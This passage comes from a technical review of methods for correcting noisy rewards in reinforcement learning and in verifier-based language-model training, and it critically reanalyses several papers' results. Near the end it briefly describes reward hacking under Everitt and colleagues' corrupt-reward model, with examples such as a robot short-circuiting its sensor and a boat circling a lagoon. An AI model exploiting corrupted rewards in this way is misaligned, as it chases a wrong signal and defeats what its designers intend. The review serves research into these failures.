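The denominator is the distance between the baseline's score and a random agent's score. When noise leaves the baseline scoring little better than random, this distance is close to zero, so even a modest improvement produces a huge percentage. The raw scores at ε = 0.4 show the benefit better. The last column shows how much of the loss caused by noise the predictor recovered.

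| Task | Best baseline, no noise | Best baseline, ε = 0.4 | Predictor, ε = 0.4 | Reported gain | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,992 | 759 | 1,578 | 110% | 66% |
| Walker2d | 2,672 | 321 | 431 | 35% | 5% |
| Reacher | −6.4 | −37.8 | −35.7 | 40% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,463 | −305 | 368 | 2,044% | 38% |

HalfCheetah accounts for most of the 557% average gain, which falls to 62% without it. The best baseline on HalfCheetah scored −305 and the random policy −272, so the formula divides an improvement of 673 points by the 33-point difference between those scores. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, excluding HalfCheetah lowers the average gain from 176% to 70%. At that noise level, the predictor recovered between 15% and 49% of the loss on each task.

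Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4 was at least twice as large as a typical reward, judging by the errors that Romoff and colleagues report for another kind of noise, which randomly replaces rewards with 0. Those errors imply that a typical reward was only about 0.05 to 0.2, apparently because the software rescaled the rewards before adding noise.

This may also be why dropped rewards did much less harm. Replacing a reward of 0.1 with 0 changes it very little, so a predictor has little variance to remove. With 60% to 80% of rewards dropped, the average gain stayed between −5% and +4%, and it reached 105% only when 95% were missing. Romoff and colleagues suggest that the network also had trouble learning when most rewards in the data were 0.

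The predictor also lowered the variance of the update targets, by an average of 60% under Gaussian noise, 77% under uniform noise and 63% with dropped rewards. Even without noise, the variance fell from 577 to 108 on Hopper and from 4.95 to 0.02 on Reacher, so the predictor must have smoothed away real differences between rewards as well as noise. This may be one reason why it lowered scores in noise-free training.

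For six Atari games, Romoff and colleagues used A2C, a policy-gradient method that estimates advantages from learned values. They trained it for 10 million steps, with three runs per setting. The average gain was −9% without noise, 685% at σ = 0.3 and 633% at σ = 0.4. Similar percentages again correspond to very different results:

- In Pong at σ = 0.3, the score rose from −20.4 to −15.1. The random policy scores −20.7, so this counts as a gain of 1,883%, although the agent still lost badly.
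- In Breakout at σ = 0.4, the score rose from 11 to 210, a gain of 2,153%. The best noise-free baseline scored 275, so the predictor had recovered about three quarters of the loss.

### Averaging does not remove bias

A predictor that minimises squared error learns the average observed reward, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is ρ⁺ + J · r*. More data makes the prediction more precise but does not remove this bias.

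Romoff and colleagues could not have found this problem in their tests. Their Gaussian noise leaves the average reward unchanged, while uniform noise and dropped rewards multiply it by 1 − ε. None of the three adds a constant to the average reward, so the best policy stays the same even when the agent can influence the length of an episode.

In CartPole at ω = 0.7, balancing earns −0.4 per step on average, and a predictor would learn that value. The table gives more scores from Wang and colleagues' test of averaging, with surrogates computed from an estimated matrix. Averaging successive rewards, as they did, would mix the rewards of good and bad actions in most tasks, but in CartPole every true reward is +1.

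| ω | Rewards used | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Averaged observed | 140.4 | 43.9 | 149.8 | 182.7 | 177.6 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate | 161.1 | 81.8 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.3 | Averaged surrogate | 161.6 | 82.2 | 159.8 | 188.4 | 198.2 |
| 0.7 | Averaged observed | 71.1 | 16.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |
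| 0.7 | Averaged surrogate | 182.3 | 79.5 | 178.9 | 195.9 | 194.2 |

Averaging the observed rewards improved all five algorithms by 5 to 15 points at ω = 0.3, where the average reward per step is still positive, but the agents still failed at ω = 0.7. Averaging the surrogates made almost no difference at ω = 0.3 and helped more at ω = 0.7, where the surrogates have a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 1.3, so there is more variation for averaging to remove. With only three runs per setting, some of these gains may be due to chance.

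Averaging removes the variance that the surrogate adds when it corrects the bias. With two reward levels, the order doesn't matter, because the correction r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J gives the same result before and after averaging. With more levels, the agent has to compute the surrogates first, because an average of several levels is usually not itself a level and so has no entry in the matrix. Either way, the designers still need a confusion matrix.

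### Predicting the likeliest reward

Chen and colleagues presented the distributional reward critic (DRC) in 2025. It can remove bias without a confusion matrix. DRC predicts the probability of each reward level, rather than the average reward, and then picks the most likely level. If a true reward of 1 is observed as 0 in 20% of cases, the average observed reward is 0.8, but the most likely observation is 1.

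To apply this to continuous rewards, Chen and colleagues extend the confusion matrix. In their generalized confusion matrix, noise moves a reward from one interval to another but keeps its position within the interval. The reward range consists of n_r intervals of length ℓ, and y is the number of the interval that contains the true reward. The noise draws a new interval ỹ from row y of the matrix and shifts the reward by the distance between the two:

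r̃ = r* + ℓ · (ỹ − y)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 3, and we divide this range into three intervals of length 1. A true reward of 0.4 lies in interval 0. If the noise moves it to interval 2, the agent observes 2.4. With enough intervals, a matrix of this kind can approximate any noise that keeps rewards within their range, with an error of at most one interval length.

The critic is a neural network that takes the state, action and next state and gives a probability for each interval. It trains on the intervals of the observed rewards. If ŷ is the interval it considers likeliest, the agent learns from

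r̂ = r̃ + ℓ · (ŷ − ỹ)

In the example, the critic has learned that this transition's reward usually falls in interval 0. The observed 2.4 lies two intervals higher, so the corrected reward is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, the true value. An observed 1.4 also becomes 0.4. Once the critic predicts the right interval, every observation of this transition gives the same corrected reward, unlike Wang and colleagues' surrogates, which would still vary between observations.

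In a preprint of the paper, Chen and colleagues prove that the critic recovers the true rewards exactly. The proof assumes that every state and action has unlimited data, the network is flexible enough, the intervals are correct, and the true interval is the one most likely to be observed.

### Learning from rare rewards

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the category that occurred. This loss ignores the order of the intervals. Early in training, an agent gets mostly poor rewards, and a critic can do well on cross-entropy by predicting a poor reward every time. It may then treat the first good rewards as noise and replace them with poor ones.

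Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cross-entropy for each observation by a weight:

weight = 1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n_r − 1)

They call the result ordinal cross-entropy. An observation in the predicted interval has a weight of 1, and one at the opposite end of the range has a weight of 2, so a rare high reward affects the critic more.

This raised the average score over all noise settings from 852 to 2,127 in HalfCheetah and from −12.2 to −7.8 in Reacher. Hopper and Walker2d improved by smaller proportions. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to episode length. Hopper and Walker2d end the episode when the robot falls, but HalfCheetah and Reacher always continue to the time limit, so good rewards are especially rare at first.

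The weights also strengthen large errors, and the proof of exact recovery covers only ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose there are two reward levels, the error rate is 0.4 and the critic predicts the right level. Of every 100 observations, the 60 correct ones count once, but the 40 wrong ones count twice, for a total of 80, which pushes the critic towards the wrong level. Once it switches, the weights reverse and push it back. With two levels, the prediction is stable only if the error rate is below one third. DRC's CartPole scores fit this calculation. It balanced the pole for 455 steps at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, 435 at 0.3 and 332 at 0.4. But the other methods also got worse between 0.3 and 0.4, so the weights may not be the cause.

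### Inferring the intervals

DRC requires the reward range and the number of intervals as inputs. If the critic uses the wrong number of intervals, its corrections can be the wrong size. With two intervals of length 1.5 in the earlier example, it would correct 2.4 to 0.9 and leave 1.4 unchanged, because 0.4 and 1.4 would lie in the same interval. Six intervals of length 0.5, or any other multiple of three, would also work, but the critic would need more data.

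A second version, the general distributional reward critic (GDRC), infers both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their losses. Suppose the true reward of 0.4 appears as 0.4 with probability 0.8, and as 1.4 or 2.4 with probability 0.1 each. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then:

| Intervals in the critic | Probabilities it has to learn | Lowest cross-entropy |
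|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.639 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.639 |

The loss rises until the critic has as many intervals as the noise and then levels off, because finer intervals only add empty categories. In real training, the loss fluctuates after that point. GDRC checks the critics from coarse to fine and votes for the last one before the increase in loss starts growing again. Votes from earlier rounds gradually lose weight, and the critic with the most votes corrects the rewards.

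This rule is a heuristic and can stop too early. If the three probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss would rise by 0.33 and then by 0.57, and GDRC would vote for two intervals.

GDRC sets the reward range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the rewards observed in the last 20 rounds of training. It discards older rewards because the agent was performing badly when it received them. When Chen and colleagues kept all the rewards, the score on HalfCheetah without noise fell from 2,698 to 1,668.

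### How well the critic works

Chen and colleagues tested the method with PPO on the same four robots as Romoff and colleagues. They used 6, 10 or 16 intervals and moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards to other intervals at random. These combinations gave 48 settings, each with 50 runs of two million steps. A method counted as winning or tying in a setting if its score was at least 95% of the best.

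DRC, which was given the intervals, won or tied in 44 of the 48 settings. It was compared with plain PPO, surrogate rewards from the true confusion matrix, and Romoff and colleagues' predictor, which was the best of the three and won or tied in 11. GDRC, which was given no information about the noise, also won or tied in 44 settings when compared with PPO and Romoff and colleagues' predictor. The predictor did better in the other four, three of which had only 10% noise, where there was little to correct.

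The table gives the scores with 70% noise. Without noise, PPO scored 2,123 on Hopper, 2,621 on HalfCheetah, 2,222 on Walker2d and −4.9 on Reacher.

| Intervals | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | PPO, observed rewards | 1,334 | −99 | 848 | −72.2 |
| 6 | Predicted average | 1,319 | −152 | 1,021 | −119.6 |
| 6 | Surrogates, known matrix | 1,319 | −139 | 501 | −39.1 |
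| 6 | GDRC | 1,936 | 540 | 967 | −40.1 |
| 6 | DRC | 1,966 | −3 | 976 | −26.3 |
| 16 | PPO, observed rewards | 1,570 | 165 | 1,077 | −69.8 |
| 16 | Predicted average | 1,405 | 164 | 1,176 | −117.7 |
| 16 | Surrogates, known matrix | 2,494 | 184 | 493 | −22.1 |
| 16 | GDRC | 2,707 | 2,054 | 2,043 | −24.0 |
| 16 | DRC | 2,774 | 2,250 | 2,100 | −7.0 |

With 16 intervals, DRC came close to noise-free training even though only 30% of the rewards were correct. With six, it failed on HalfCheetah, probably because the errors were concentrated in fewer intervals. The 70% of observations that are wrong average less than 5% per interval when spread over 15 wrong intervals, but 14% when spread over five. Chen and colleagues note that the errors are also less evenly distributed when there are fewer intervals. One wrong interval can then receive almost as many observations as the true one, or even more.

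Averaging did much worse here than in Romoff and colleagues' own tests. Chen and colleagues found it about as good as plain PPO overall but clearly harmful on Reacher. They suggest that learning to predict rewards sometimes hurts more than the lower variance helps.

The methods were closer under the kinds of noise that Romoff and colleagues had used. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on each of the four robots with Gaussian noise, uniform noise between −1 and 1, and uniform noise over the task's whole reward range. GDRC won or tied in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the predicted average did so in 7. GDRC's total should perhaps be 11, because its score for HalfCheetah under uniform noise is 2,332 in the main table but averages 2,784 in the appendix's detailed results. GDRC's advantage was largest for Reacher with noise over the whole reward range, where it scored −8.4, PPO −31.4 and the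 predicted average −43.5.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 2 did little damage to PPO in these tests, probably because Chen and colleagues added it to rewards of ordinary size. The rewards in Romoff and colleagues' tests were much smaller. A predictor that removes variance can't help much if the variance was doing little harm.

Chen and colleagues also tested DRC on the two control tasks that Wang and colleagues had used. On Pendulum, with 17 intervals and 70% noise, DRC scored −149, compared with −323 for uncorrected DDPG and −291 for surrogate rewards computed from the known matrix. At 90% noise, DRC's score fell to −438 but was still the best. On CartPole, they tested error rates only up to 0.4, and DRC did best at each one.

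The extra computation is small. A robot run took 26 minutes with plain PPO, 30 with DRC and 34 with GDRC.

### What the critic adds to voting

Like majority voting, DRC takes the most frequent observation as the true one, but it does not need repeated visits to the same state. Its network gives similar predictions for similar transitions, so a thousand observations from slightly different robot positions can count as votes on roughly the same reward.

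Replacing rewards with a learned prediction works only if similar transitions have similar rewards. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and the critic doesn't yet distinguish the exit from the squares around it. Most of the rewards observed in that area are 0, so the critic replaces the exit's true reward of 1 with 0. The ordinal weights reduce this risk but don't remove it.

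The critic also fails in the same cases as voting. In the earlier three-level example, DRC would set every reward to 0 for the action worth 2, and in CartPole at ω = 0.7, it would change every +1 to −1.

Like voting, the critic requires true rewards that are not random. If an action's true reward is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, DRC learns a reward of 0 even without noise, while Romoff and colleagues' predictor learns the correct average of 0.4. Predicting the average is therefore suitable when true rewards are random and the noise is unbiased, and predicting the most likely reward is suitable when true rewards are fixed and the noise is biased. Neither method can correct an error that occurs every time in the same situation, because the predictor learns it as if it were the true reward.

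## Correcting verifier errors in language-model training

A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so majority voting lacks the repeated observations it needs. El Mansouri and colleagues instead measure a verifier's error rates before training, on answers they already know to be right or wrong. They then use these rates to correct the updates of GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

### What group averaging leaves to correct

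Suppose a verifier with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2 accepts two of five answers. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.4, so the accepted answers get an advantage of 0.6 and the rejected ones −0.4. With the surrogate rewards 1.286 and −0.143, the advantages become 0.857 and −0.571, which are the old advantages divided by J = 0.7. Subtracting the average already removes the shift ρ⁺, so the correction only restores the scale.

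GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the surrogates increase by the same factor. The advantages are therefore 1.22 and −0.82 with or without surrogates. Replacing r̃ with any a · r̃ + b leaves the advantages unchanged if a is positive and reverses their signs if a is negative.

Noise still affects GRPO, because the observed rewards have a different standard deviation from the true ones. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the true standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). The observed one is σ̃ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = ρ⁺ + J · p. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, on average,

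noisy reward update = J · (σ/σ̃) · clean reward update

With the error rates above, the factor J · σ/σ̃ is 0.70 at p = 0.5, but 0.45 at p = 0.05 and 0.36 at p = 0.95. Noise therefore slows GRPO most on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right.

### The corrected update

The corrected algorithm computes each answer's advantage in three steps:

1. It replaces the observed reward with the surrogate r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J.
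2. It subtracts the group's average surrogate.
3. It divides the result by M, which is 1 for Dr. GRPO and an estimate of σ for GRPO.

To estimate σ, El Mansouri and colleagues start from the variance of the surrogates in the group and subtract the part that comes from noise, with the average surrogate, r̄, as an estimate of the share of correct answers:

Z = Var(r̂) − [ r̄ · ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − r̄) · ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺) ] / J²

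Z equals the true variance on average, but it can be negative in a single group. The algorithm therefore uses M = √max(Z, ε), where ε is a small positive number.

This can go wrong in small groups, and the experiments used groups of only five answers. One of their reward models had ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324. If it accepts four of five answers, Z is 0.945 − 1.098 = −0.153. The acceptance rate of 80% is higher than the 68% expected if every answer were right, so the formula counts all the variation as noise. With true rewards, the language model would probably learn nothing from this group, but dividing by √ε makes the advantages very large. If ε were 0.01, the rejected answer would get an advantage of −17.4, compared with −2 in ordinary GRPO.

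The estimate of σ also restores the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions, which Liu and colleagues consider a distortion. Dr. GRPO avoids both problems because its M is always 1.

### How noise lowers the end point under a KL penalty

In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, noise with a positive J changes how fast the language model learns but not where it ends up. With a KL penalty, noise changes the endpoint too. The objective is then the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and training settles where the two balance. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model.

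El Mansouri and colleagues calculate this balance for GRPO. If the starting model answers a question correctly with probability p_ref, and each update fully optimises the objective, the next success rate is

p_next = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−J / (β σ̃)) )

Without noise, J is 1 and σ̃ equals σ. The paper proves that noise always lowers the final success rate, although this rate stays above p_ref.

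With p_ref = 0.3, ρ⁺ = 0.1, ρ⁻ = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate settles at about 64% under noise but rises to practically 100% without it. As the model improves, σ shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it makes the clean reward signal outgrow the penalty. Noise prevents this because σ̃ never falls below 0.4. Halving β to 0.5 raises the final success rate under noise to 91%.

With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the formula gives an end point of practically 100% even for J = 0.1. The same holds for Dr. GRPO, where the exponent is −J/β. The KL penalty therefore does not explain why noisy training scored up to 31 points lower than clean training. More likely causes are the limited length of training and the extra variance.

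More computation may not remove such losses either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The accuracy gap between training with noisy rewards and training with clean ones persisted even when the models generated many more answers per question.

### Measuring the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, with their correct answers, for calibration. They corrupt half of the answers by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to code. They estimate ρ⁺ as the share of corrupted answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ as the share of intact answers that it rejects. The other 80% of the questions need no reference answers, because the verifier supplies their rewards.

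The verifiers were three publicly available reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. A positive score counted as a reward of 1 and a negative score as 0.

| Reward model | Task | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.237 |

The paper also proves how many answers are enough. With probability at least 1 − η, the estimated J is within a proportion δ of the true value if there are at least

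m = 2 / (δ² J²) · log(4/η)

answers of each kind. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so 20% gives about 747 intact and 747 corrupted answers. At 95% confidence, this guarantees an error in J of at most 0.108. The typical error would be much smaller, at about 0.02 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM.

But the reported rates seem to come from a smaller sample. The appendix gives this model's rates as 0.2157 and 0.3235, and no whole number of errors out of 747 produces either figure. They match 22 and 33 errors out of 102, and AceMath's rates are also multiples of 1/102. With 102 answers of each kind, the typical error in J would be about 0.06.

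Errors in estimating the two rates do little harm in Dr. GRPO, because the advantages depend on the rates only through J. A wrong estimate of J scales every reward update by the same factor. If the true J is 0.46 and the estimate is 0.52, the updates are 12% too small. GRPO is more sensitive to these errors because both rates enter Z separately.

A larger sample would not help if the corrupted answers are unlike the language model's own mistakes. A reward model may reject a worked solution with a changed number but accept a fluent argument that starts from a wrong assumption. The measured ρ⁺ would then be too low. The language model's mistakes also change during training, while the estimated rates stay the same.

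### Results with artificial noise

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct verdicts at random with known probabilities. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent. With clean rewards, Qwen reached 74.33% and Llama 65.69%.

| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
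|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

Qwen's gain grows with the noise, from 0.7 to 8.0 points. Llama's gains are largest at moderate noise, and in three settings its corrected runs beat clean training, by up to 5.4 points. Removing bias cannot explain why they beat clean training, since a perfect correction only restores the clean update on average. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, which would help the model generalise. Alternatively, the clean Llama run may have turned out badly by chance.

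Three larger models were trained on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The correction raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 3.6 to 6.7 points for two Qwen3 models but by only 0.5 and 0.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Without correction, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.01% at J = 0.7 and 52.56% at J = 0.3, the noisier setting. More noise should not raise accuracy, so differences of about 1.5 points between single runs may well be due to chance.

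### Results with real reward models

The correction again improved every score with the three reward models and Dr. GRPO. The mathematics results are for GSM8K, and the code results are for APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Reward model | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61 | 74.88 | 2.27 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98 | 68.50 | 4.52 |
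| AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90 | 73.20 | 2.30 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52 | 59.21 | 6.69 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.01 | 10.50 | 1.49 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.55 | 8.68 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract reports the largest gains, 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Llama's gain in code amounts to about five of the 3,765 test problems.

The correction cannot remove a reward model's systematic errors. With Dr. GRPO, it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number, so a wrong answer that the reward model accepts still gets as large an advantage as a right one.

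### Larger steps, weaker penalties and chance

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL coefficient β by J would have the same effect. At J = 0.7, the learning rate would be 1.43 times as high and β would be 0.007 instead of 0.01. Developers can tune both settings without measuring error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues do not compare their method with other learning rates or KL penalties, so their results do not show whether calibration is better than ordinary tuning.

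The gains are harder to explain because the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying all gradients by 1/J therefore barely changes the steps, and the correction mainly weakens the KL penalty. It would be surprising if lowering β from 0.01 to 0.007 raised Llama's accuracy by 11 points. But the corrected run won in all 22 Dr. GRPO comparisons above, so chance alone is not a convincing explanation either.

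The paper does compare the correction with clipping, which the main experiments left out. In 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B, adding ordinary PPO clipping helped about as much as adding the correction:

| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Neither | Correction only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 51.30 | 58.01 | 56.95 | 60.95 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 47.04 | 52.78 | 53.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 41.77 | 47.40 | 48.52 | 56.18 |

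Combining clipping with the correction worked best, so clipping does not replace the correction. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, part of the damage in the main experiments may come from the lack of clipping rather than from the noise. With very tight clipping, the correction added about 1 point at the two lower noise levels and subtracted 1.2 points at the highest.

Surrogate rewards alone cannot change GRPO's advantages, so GRPO runs with and without them should score the same except for chance variation. Comparing these runs gives a rough estimate of that variation. All three comparisons used Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

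| Source of rewards | Uncorrected | Surrogates only | Surrogates and estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (ρ⁺ = 0.2, ρ⁻ = 0.1) | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The first two columns differ by 0.29, 3.65 and 0.76 points. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the 3.65-point drop as evidence that the surrogates need the estimated σ to work. But by their own argument, surrogates alone should neither help nor harm, so the drop more likely shows how much equivalent runs can vary. Although all experiments used the same fixed seed, tiny rounding differences can change one token in an answer and eventually make training runs diverge.

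The full correction gained 2.15, 2.65 and 2.81 points over uncorrected GRPO, each less than the largest difference between equivalent runs. All three gains are positive, which is encouraging, but establishing an effect of this size would take several runs per setting. Llama's gains of 10 points or more under Dr. GRPO are harder to attribute to chance, although the paper has no repeated Llama runs to show how much its scores vary.

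### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction uses the surrogate rewards described earlier. The forward correction gives accepted and rejected answers different weights in the policy gradient and requires only ρ⁻.

Weighting accepted answers by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by −(1 − ρ⁻) gives right answers an average weight of 0 and wrong answers an average weight of −J, where J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺. For example, if the verifier rejects 20% of right answers (ρ⁻ = 0.2) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (ρ⁺ = 0.1), the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Adding the same constant to every weight does not change the average policy gradient,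 so only the gap of 0.7 between right and wrong answers matters. The average update is therefore J times the update from an error-free verifier and points in the same direction.

| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Correction | Accepted | Rejected | Average if right | Average if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | Backward | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Backward | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
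| 0.4 and 0.5 | Forward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The forward weights are the observed reward minus a baseline of 1 − ρ⁻, so they change the variance but not the average update. This baseline equals the acceptance rate of a model that is always right, so it suits a model that is nearly always right. The forward weights also stay between −1 and 1, while the backward weights grow without limit as J approaches zero. If an algorithm subtracts the group average from the forward weights, the baseline cancels and ordinary Dr. GRPO remains, so the weights make a difference only if they are applied after that step.

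In Cai and colleagues' experiments on mathematical reasoning, both corrections did better than uncorrected training, both with artificial noise and with real verifiers. The forward correction learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise, as its smaller weights would suggest. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also report that uncorrected noise damaged abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

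The benefits of correction seem to depend on the kind of error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found no consistent gain from the forward correction when the wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes.

### Rechecking rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate ρ⁻ during training. A rule-based checker judges every answer, and a small language model rechecks some of the rejected ones, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. The estimate can therefore follow changes in the answers of the model being trained, unlike a calibration done once before training.

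Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers. The language model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones and judges nine of them right. This suggests that about 90 of the 600 are right. If all the accepted answers are right, the estimate of ρ⁻ is 90/(400 + 90) = 0.18. With only 60 rechecks, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.27, so the method has to combine results from many batches. Mistakes by the language model also carry over into the estimate.

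For a typical rule-based checker, the correction is small. At the rates Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 (10.4% false negatives and no false positives), the backward correction raises the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to 1.12 and leaves the reward for a rejected answer at 0. This makes up for the missing rewards on average, but correct answers that the checker rejected still get no reward.

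Rechecking can also correct individual verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. The checker had rejected them mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Correcting such verdicts during training raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Unlike a change of scale, this method rewards the wrongly rejected answers themselves, but it requires rechecking many more answers.

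Rechecking rejected answers reveals nothing about wrong answers that the checker accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are generally not enough to identify these errors either. Finding them requires independent checks of accepted answers.

### Flipped preference labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) had earlier applied the same inversion to human preferences, in *Provably Robust DPO*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, with a loss that falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly. If people mislabel a share ε of the pairs at random, the corrected loss is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the loss for the given label minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the loss for the opposite label. At ε = 0.2, these weights are 1.33 and 0.33. On average, the corrected loss equals the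 loss on correctly labelled pairs. For a single pair, it simplifies to the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin by which the model favours the labelled answer, so increasing the margin lowers it without limit, even if the label is wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) later proved that severe label errors still have some influence under existing alignment losses, and proposed a loss that removes it.

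### Errors that cluster by question

Using a single pair of error rates assumes that the verifier is equally error-prone on every question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this assumption on 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics questions. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53. Eight answers with this correlation provide as much information about the verifier's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent answers.

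The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was 0.69 for answers with square roots, 0.66 for intervals and 0.47 for fractions, but near zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that differences in difficulty may explain some of the correlation. A false negative can occur only when an answer is correct, so a question that the model never answers correctly has none. The errors could therefore be independent within each question, which is all that the theory of El Mansouri and colleagues requires, but their experiments use the same two error rates for every question.

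Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 5% of correct whole-number answers and 40% of correct fractions. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is then 0.95 for whole-number questions and 0.6 for fraction questions. If both types are equally common, a global correction divides by 0.775, which makes reward updates 1.23 and 0.77 times the size they would be with a perfect checker. The average scale is right, but whole-number questions still count 58% more than fraction questions, as they did before the correction. Using separate error rates for each answer type would remove this imbalance.

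Even separate rates don't help when the checker rejects every answer in a group. In Xin's data, about 65% of the groups had identical rewards for all eight answers. Most of these groups probably came from questions the model always got right or always got wrong. But if the checker rejects eight right answers because they all use the same unfamiliar notation, every advantage is zero, and dividing by J leaves it at zero.

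## Why an optimizing agent breaks the random-noise model

Error rates describe how a sensor or checker performs on average, but an agent doesn't choose its actions at random. It searches for the actions with the highest observed reward, and some of those may rank highest only because their reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues analysed this problem in 2017.

### Errors tied to particular states

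Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In state s, the agent observes

r̃(s) = C_s( r*(s) )

The corruption function C_s is deterministic. It leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, it turns every reward into 1. In the boat race, where the designers might care about finishing time, it raises the observed reward only on the loop through the lagoon.

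Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which here means the true reward it loses by not acting as well as possible. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, they consider its worst-case regret across all the possible environments.

### Why every agent needs some assumption

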